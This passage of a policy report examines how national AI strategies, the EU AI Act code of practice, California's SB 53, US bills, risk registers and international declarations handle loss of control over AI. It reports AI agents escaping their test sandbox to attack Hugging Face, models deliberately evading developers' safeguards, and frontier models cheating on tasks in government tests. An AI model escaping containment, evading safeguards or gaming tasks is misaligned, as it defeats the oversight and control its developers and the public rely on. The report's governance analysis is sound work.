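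South Korea's 2024 national strategy aimed to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. That November, the government opened an AI Safety Institute to work on dangers including loss of control, technical failures and misuse. Japan opened its own institute in February 2024, but its 2025 AI law puts more weight on promoting AI than on restricting it.

The table applies the four questions to each country's plan and, where relevant, to the institutions that do the work.

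| Country and plan | Names loss of control? | Assesses how likely or severe it is? | Makes a body responsible? | Funds or requires action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, "AI for All" (2026) | No, but the AI minister did so in September 2026 | No | Only for AI risks in general: the safety institute | C$50 million for the institute, and later C$150 million for LawZero |
| Australia, *National AI Plan* (2025) | Not directly, but it calls AGI an emerging threat | Not in public | Security agencies for AGI, and the safety institute for AI risks in general | A$29.9 million for the institute |
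| UK, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) | No | No | Not in the plan, but the AI Security Institute studies it | Support for the institute, and £15 million to launch its alignment programme |
| EU, *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) | No | No | Not in the plan | Not in the plan, but the AI Act creates duties |
| India, *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) | Yes | No | Only for AI risks in general | Voluntary measures |
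| South Korea, national strategy and safety institute (2024) | Yes, in the institute's mission | No | The safety institute | Support for the institute |

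## Do laws, risk registers and international agreements cover the risk?

Laws cover loss of control better than national AI strategies do. The European Union and California require companies that build frontier models to address it. EU officials are also preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their escaped agents. Public risk registers mostly omit the risk, partly because of how officials compile them. International declarations often mention it but are not binding.

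### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted with other independent experts.

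Every company that signs the code must examine loss of control, along with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The code's appendix, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control, so it already contains much of the argument about instrumental convergence.

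Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must:

1. Write scenarios in which people lose control of the model.
2. Test the model's abilities and tendencies, and normally let independent outsiders test them too.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the results with risk levels that it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.
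6. Report all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

No government has published such an estimate in its own AI plan. A company may give its estimate as a word, such as "moderate", instead of a number.

The companies also choose their own risk levels. These must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. One developer might decide to stop when a model can copy itself to a second computer. Another might stop only when a model can keep its copies running for a month while engineers try to delete them. Both could follow the code, although the second would accept far more danger. The AI Office can challenge either choice, but the code sets no common limit.

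Companies must also report serious incidents by a deadline that runs from when they learn their model was involved. They have two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying itself out of secure storage), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. If the code applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had until about July 25 to report it, five days after it identified the agents as its own.

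OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The AI Office can still find that a company that signed the code has broken the law.

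### Does EU law apply to a model under test?

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). European companies therefore have to follow rules on losing control of AI before most of the rules on biased hiring software apply.

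The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, and it can fine companies for misleading answers (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the procedure). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

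In early November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies did report incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A reporting duty alone cannot fix the companies' lack of knowledge about their own agents.

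Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission officially says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face included research models that OpenAI did not plan to release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the EU could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

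On the official's reading, a company has no duty to contain a model under test until containment fails. The threat of a fine may still make developers more careful beforehand. But if the courts read the exemption broadly, the law will not cover the stage at which the most serious known incidents happened. Samwald and colleagues wrote the code to cover development before release, so companies that signed it may have promised more than the law requires.

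The EU also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November, several research groups and two members of the European Parliament called on the EU to build up its own capacity to verify companies' claims, including claims about how much computing power they use (letter summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Most leading American AI developers are based in the state. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

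Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they approach such risks, and must keep it up to date. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the text, quotes the word "approaches", which is weak because a company must describe its method but the law does not specify how good the method must be. But companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A promise that a company made voluntarily can therefore become the basis of a lawsuit.

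| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What must they do about loss of control? | Assess it, and under the code go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Publish and follow their own framework |
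| How soon must they report an incident? | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | Yes | No |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a 3% fine is €1.5 billion, whereas a single violation in California would cost at most $1 million. Such a company has more to fear from the publicity of a California violation than from the fine.

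SB 53 is stronger than EU law in one respect, because it covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU's exemption for research might exclude. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use. The public can't read the summaries, because lawmakers exempted them from the state's public records law, according to a digest by the law firm Sidley.

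It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists another kind of reportable incident, in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. OpenAI's agents did that, but the law also requires that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and whether it did is open to argument. Requiring a report whenever a model leaves its test environment would be simpler, and would give officials more time to prepare before an escape hurts someone.

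In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* also lists Illinois among the states with AI safeguards.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. The bill most directly about loss of control is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Developers would have to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would collect evidence on how likely a loss of control is and then propose permanent rules to Congress. The bill would thus make a public body responsible for judging that likelihood, which the Action Plan does not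 do. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* cites this bill, SB 53 and the EU code as evidence that officials have taken up the term "loss of control", but says they still lack a shared understanding of what it means.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks from AI, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

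In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the bill would work. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each lab periodically. The lab could pay its evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

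The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The July attack caused far less damage than that, so the government would have struggled to show that those agents met the test. If agents did come close to meeting it, officials might have very little time to go to court.

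Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it would let the government make fewer rules and give it less power to shut models down in an emergency. He also partly defended the draft, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse a power to shut down its models.

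Anthropic has reason to worry about that, because in June the government used export controls to force the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic is protecting its business at the expense of safety. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless a strong federal law existed. The company has since promised to rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web.

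These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. In November, Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. The next Congress may therefore be more willing to regulate AI, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

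### How a risk register ranks dangers

In a national risk assessment, officials list the emergencies that could affect the country. For each one, they describe a scenario and judge how likely it is within a set period and how much harm it would do. They then plot the scenarios on a chart of likelihood against impact, which ministers and local emergency planners use to decide what to prepare for.

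In a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson showed how much the ranking depends on four choices that officials seldom explain: the time horizon, the discount rate, the scenario and the decision rule.

The effect of the **time horizon** is easy to calculate. If a catastrophe has the same chance of happening every year, then

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

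Suppose the yearly chance is 0.5%. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. The last column shows the score on Britain's likelihood scale, which runs from 1 to 5.

| Period | Chance of at least one catastrophe | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.0% | 2 |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 3 |
| 25 years | 11.8% | 4 |

The danger is the same in every row, but it looks negligible over two years and serious over 25. British officials generally look two years ahead for malicious attacks and five for accidents and natural hazards. Both periods are short for a risk that could grow as AI improves.

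The **discount rate** determines how much less future harm counts than present harm. At 3.5% a year, the British Treasury's standard rate, £100 billion of damage in 25 years counts as £42 billion today. At 7%, it counts as £18 billion.

Risk registers usually assess each risk using a single scenario, so the choice of scenario matters. Britain uses a "reasonable worst case", which leaves out versions of an event that officials consider too unlikely. For AI, they might choose a scenario in which an agent disables a hospital network for a week, and never assess a permanent loss of control.

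The **decision rule** is how officials combine likelihood and impact. In a hypothetical comparison, a flood with a 20% chance of killing 50 people has 10 expected deaths, and an AI catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of killing a million has 1,000. But the highest impact score on the British scale covers everything above 1,000 deaths, so a million deaths score the same as 1,001. The flood gets 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and the AI catastrophe gets 1 and 5. Multiplying the scores, a common shortcut, would give 12 for the flood and 5 for the catastrophe, although the catastrophe has a hundred times as many expected deaths.

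Boyd and Wilson then checked whether cautious assumptions could justify leaving global catastrophes out of national risk registers. They applied substantial discount rates and counted only harm to people alive at the time. The risks still came out as far more important than their absence from the registers suggests. This result depends on likelihood estimates, which for AI are as shaky as the surveys described earlier, but it does show that discounting the future does not by itself explain the omission.

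### What Britain and the United States have assessed

The 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register covers 89 risks, but loss of control over AI is not among them. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuing pressure like antimicrobial resistance, and now covers such risks in a separate document. This category is reasonable for misinformation or a gradual handover of decisions to AI. It fits much less well for an AI agent that breaks into a power company's network, because that would be a sudden emergency. Britain also has a classified risk assessment, which may include such a case.

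In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years. They also had to update the government's emergency plans to cover protecting civilians in such a catastrophe.

RAND carried out the public assessment for the US government and released it in October 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers took catastrophic AI risk seriously. They thought AI could cause harm directly and make other dangers worse, but considered the size of the risk highly uncertain. The Action Plan that the White House published nine months later does not name loss of control. The 2022 act binds federal agencies but not AI companies, and it has no penalty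 for a government that ignores the findings.

### International texts

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named "unintended issues of control" as one possible reason. The declaration created no duties, and it now matters mainly as evidence that the US and Chinese governments had acknowledged this risk before they wrote their current plans.

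The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had supported the first edition, did not. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so backing it would not have committed the United States to anything. But the refusal makes it harder for officials elsewhere to say that the country where most frontier developers are based shares the findings.

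The United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 listed superintelligence that could become difficult to control among the risks of AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*. The panel advises governments but has no power to regulate.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, 2026, contains the most detailed promises so far. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories promised:

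- They will evaluate advanced models for loss of control as well as misuse, and put the results that are not sensitive in a public database.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports about serious incidents, including possible losses of control.
- Developers will build in ways to interrupt their models.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, and will give whistleblowers secure channels.

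A shared database could soon be useful, since the Commission had been learning about some incidents from the news. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies that signed can break their promises without legal consequences, unless the promise also appears in a framework that SB 53 requires them to publish.

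Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He told a summit in Barbados that they could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. His call is not binding, and he cannot make states negotiate. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for most of the year he proposed.

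### How much of the gap remains?

Countries with no law on frontier models still benefit from the European and Californian laws. If OpenAI makes a model safer to satisfy the EU's AI Office, Canadians and Australians will probably use the same model. But their governments have no say in what counts as an acceptable risk, and the AI Office has no duty to warn them about an incident.

The laws also do not cover some dangerous cases. A foreign developer that sells nothing in Europe and does no business in California has no duties under either law. Once people have downloaded a model, neither the EU nor California can recall every copy.

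The largest remaining gap is in emergency planning. Almost all the binding duties fall on AI companies, and the two main laws rely on a company to notice the problem, report it and stop its own model. If the company cannot, someone has to decide whether to disconnect a hospital or a bank, ask cloud providers to shut down computers, and warn other countries. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 assigns those decisions to anyone. A national government could assign them in an AI strategy or an emergency plan without waiting for a treaty.

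## Why is the risk left out, and can the omission be defended?

Few governments have assigned those decisions to anyone. Officials rarely record why they left a subject out of a plan, but the best-supported explanations are that economic ministries write most AI strategies to promote growth, and that until September 2026 few voters thought much about losing control of AI. Leaving the risk out of a growth plan is defensible if another part of the government is dealing with it, but much harder to defend if nobody is.

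### Growth, rivalry and doubt

Australia's industry department wrote the country's national AI plan, and Canada's strategy is mainly meant to get businesses to use AI. An official with an adoption target has little reason to add a passage that might put people off. Patriquin (2025), in *They say Canada’s AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, found this attitude among Canadian business figures, who blamed Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for the country's slow uptake of AI. One of them, Nicole Janssen, who runs an AI consultancy and sat on the government's AI advisory council with Bengio, argued that scaremongering had led to low AI literacy, which led to low adoption. In its strategy six months later, the government called low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption. Officials may have reached that view without her, so the timing at most suggests that she influenced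 them.

A government with a mandate for growth can still mention the risk. Britain's 2021 strategy, which aimed to make the country an AI superpower, included a sentence about non-aligned AGI.

Fear of falling behind is easiest to document in the United States, where the Action Plan opens with a race for dominance. People in smaller countries share it. "If we do not grab ahold of this opportunity, we will not compete," Janssen told Brownell (2023) in *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic. But rivalry explains why governments would refuse to restrict AI better than it explains why they would refuse to study the risk, since they can estimate how likely loss of control is without slowing down any company.

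Doubt about the evidence probably mattered as well. Governments have rarely given their reasons for the omission, but India's first strategy set general AI aside because most experts thought it was far off. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. An official who had read them would have had good reason to hesitate to include the risk in a strategy. However, the review's literature search dates from September 2024, so it could not cover the 2026 incidents. It also left out blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place.

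Companies may also have lobbied to keep the subject out of national strategies, but there is no good public evidence that they did. Some companies opposed an earlier California AI safety bill, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. That shows that companies fight particular legal duties, but not that they influence what governments put in their strategies. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking governments to help slow AI down.

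Countries without frontier developers may also say little because they think they have little influence. The adviser's remark in Ottawa that "nothing would happen" if Canada called for a pause fits this explanation, but one remark at a private meeting is weak evidence. India and Australia also lack a leading frontier developer, yet their plans come closer to naming the danger than the American plan does.

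### What the news covered and voters noticed

Governments tend to respond to public worries, which the news influences. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the articles that reported negative effects of AI, 16,312 from 27 countries, and to sort those effects into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

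Existential risk, which in this study included loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.24% of the articles, or about 1,180. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, in 32.9%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o often assigned effects to different categories than the human coders did. Still, journalists had not ignored existential risk, which appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental damage did.

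Voters paid even less attention. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or technological change as the country's most important issue. Many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but few rank it above other problems, so politicians can safely do nothing about it.

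Governments also neglect dangers that nobody calls science fiction. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that expert panels had made since the 2009 flu pandemic, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster and give them little credit for preparing. If so, governments might have neglected loss of control even if every expert had agreed about the risk.

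Public attention rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, and parents at a school hockey game questioned a New Jersey congressman about it, according to *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings faded because the public was not ready for them, and that the Hugging Face attack and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had since made the issue more serious. All the national plans described so far came out before Coxon resigned, so low public interest helps explain why they omit the risk, but it will be a poor excuse for omitting it from the next ones.

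### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case against planning around superintelligence is Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to build products with each new method and people then have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories bought electric motors long before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the whole building around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

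Their view of control starts from a distinction between capability and power. A capable system can do difficult things, whereas a powerful one has the access and authority to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, and they see two points at which people could prevent a loss of control:

capability → power → loss of control

Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a highly capable system from gaining power, so they focus on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training can make a model reliably safe in every setting, and would instead limit what it can access.

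A hospital could apply this to an AI system that orders medicines. The system would get login details only for the pharmacy. A separate program would block any order above a set quantity, staff could cancel orders before delivery, and an auditor would check the records each month. Staff would not have to approve each order, a requirement that Narayanan and Kapoor think usually leads people to approve things without checking them. Even if the system had a strange goal, these limits could keep it from doing much to pursue it.

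They also doubt that a superintelligence would leave people helpless, because people would have AI tools of their own. They made two testable predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

On this view, companies have strong reasons to keep AI under control. If a robot told to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, did well in self-driving cars, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

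Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help determine whether it is. A similar case is the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

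They therefore reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can price a car policy because there have been millions of accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements.

### Resilience instead of restriction

A government that is unsure which view of AI is right cannot simply compromise between them, because a policy that reduces risk under one view can increase it under the other. Licensing only three companies to build powerful models would help if superintelligence is the main danger, since officials would have only three companies to watch. But if AI is a normal technology, the policy would make the country depend on three products, and a flaw in one could affect thousands of businesses at once. Narayanan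 and Kapoor also object on principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm whatever its source. The measures they think would help in any future include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour some measures, such as releasing models openly, that they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

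Even if ministers accepted their whole argument, it would not justify a plan that omits the subject entirely. It supports leaving out a licensing system or a ban, but they also recommend incident reporting and early warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor later argued, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, and that the main limits on its power lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, extended the case against restrictions meant to prevent misuse. The paper argued that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but rivals can copy an AI capability within months. It suggested that governments neglect resilience because many agencies have to cooperate on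 it, whereas a president needs only one signature to order a company to stop.

In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* that July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though that possibility did not worry him much. After Coxon's resignation, the pair conceded that governments are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks. They still think the extinction warnings are sincere but wrong. However, they said Dario Amodei's fear that agents could take over the whole internet at least deserves study.

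### How well has the argument held up?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, which counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that OpenAI had switched off the kind of ordinary safeguards they recommend. The incident supports their choice of remedies better than their account of when danger begins. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since discussed such cases at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they present as a middle ground between cybersecurity and AI safety.

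The market has not eliminated misbehaviour either. Every frontier model that Britain's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat some of the time, and customers keep buying frontier models. Cheating on a coding task harms a buyer much less than a car crash does, so the record of self-driving cars may be a poor guide.

Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard if governments are working to speed it up, as Canada and China are. A minister who relies on slow adoption to keep AI safe should not set adoption targets without considering what happens when they are met.

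The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, disputes the argument more fundamentally. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim, among others, that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Limits on access work only as long as the system cannot get round them, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can look inside a model and use AI to detect deception, while further defences protect the systems it might attack. Neither side can prove its case yet, because both cases depend on how well safeguards would hold against systems that do not exist.

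Governments that wait for a clear sign of trouble may not have time to prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if AI does not develop as the two expect, but that readiness takes time to build. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists to build the institutions to govern it, because building them will take years. A country where nobody understands frontier models would also struggle to recognise that AI had stopped developing as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

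### Does talk of extinction help the industry?

Some critics think governments should leave existential risk out of their AI strategies because the warnings serve the companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about enormous future dangers so that discrimination and deepfakes look small, and so that only the companies seem able to manage the technology. He contrasts AI executives with the tobacco bosses who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research.

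Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril has no document showing a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

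The EU has since postponed its rules on software that screens job applicants, while its rules on loss of control have taken effect. This fits his account, but nobody has shown that talk of extinction caused the delay, and the rules now in force apply to the companies he accuses. Also, if the industry's most successful strategy were to fill politics with existential risk, national AI strategies ought to be full of it, but they are not.

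Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes the objection without alleging a conspiracy. It argues that people in Silicon Valley may believe their own warnings, but that the warnings flatter them as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and journalists then treat them as the only experts worth asking. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in the article that rules based on a "future fantasy" distract governments from the technology they already have. Bareis and colleagues similarly want regulators to look harder at the power of big technology companies.

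The opposing view is that the warnings are terrible marketing. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they give politicians a reason to pause data centres just when the labs must grow to justify their valuations. It also notes that whistleblowers can gain book deals and jobs from speaking out, though that does not make them wrong.

Whether the warnings crowd out attention to other harms is partly a question of fact. The study by Allaham and colleagues found about seven articles on societal risks for every one on existential risk, which is hard to describe as crowding out. The balance may have been different in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Coxon's prediction of doom got far more attention than the documented attacks by agents that summer. Officials have limited time, so a long parliamentary inquiry into extinction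 could delay a law on deepfakes. But incident reporting and outside audits help with both kinds of harm, and a government can deal with everyday harms while also planning for disasters.

### Who pays for the warnings?

Brownell described the campaign about existential risk as coordinated and well funded. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the March 2023 letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction, had both received money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had also given $30 million to OpenAI and was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. The founder of a Canadian campaign group had received two grants, of $87,000 and $17,000, from a fund that Open Philanthropy supported.

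The Future of Life Institute replied that it had taken nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organisation. Amir Hajian, an executive at a small AI company, suspected that the leading labs wanted expensive safety rules to keep out competitors like his. All these people have interests. Janssen sells AI consulting, and a small developer like Hajian's company gains from lighter rules.

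A funder's interest does not refute an argument, because anyone can check the reasoning, such as whether an agent with a bad goal would have reason to avoid retraining. Funding matters more when the evidence is a person's judgement. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that the funding probably influences which subjects junior researchers choose. Over time, that could produce a large group of experts who all think the danger is serious. Carlsmith wrote his estimate for Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey of American security officials. Readers have good reason to trust those numbers less than the records of the 2026 incidents, which came largely from companies that had reason to play the incidents down.

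### Is a growth strategy the wrong document?

A more practical defence is that security agencies and emergency planners are better placed to deal with the danger. The economists and industry officials who write AI strategies have no expertise in AI agents that escape human control, and a paragraph from them about the risk would give nobody new powers to address it. Britain has a public institute but doesn't mention the risk in its growth plan. A government could reasonably prefer that approach to a strategy that expresses a lot of concern but sets up no institute.

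This defence holds only if someone else is addressing the risk. The EU has its law, but Canada had little to cite in June 2026, and the public cannot check the work of Australia's security agencies.

Governments don't apply the principle consistently either. Canada's strategy covers deepfakes, children's safety and election misinformation, all of which other laws and agencies also address. A growth plan can also affect how hard it would be to keep control of AI, because it determines how quickly hospitals and ministries become dependent on it. Governments could answer most of this objection by adding one sentence that names the agency responsible for the danger.

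### When cheap preparation is worth it

A government may lose far more if it is unprepared for a disaster than the money it would waste preparing for one that never comes.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country $10,000 per resident. Basic preparation costs $1 per resident a year, the low end of the pandemic estimate, and would prevent 5% of the damage. Broad restrictions on AI cost $500 per resident a year in lost growth and would prevent half of it. All these figures are illustrations. Then

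expected yearly benefit = yearly chance × share of damage prevented × $10,000

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Benefit of preparation that costs $1 | Worth it? | Benefit of restrictions that cost $500 | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.05 | No | $0.50 | No |
| 0.2% | $1 | Breaks even | $10 | No |
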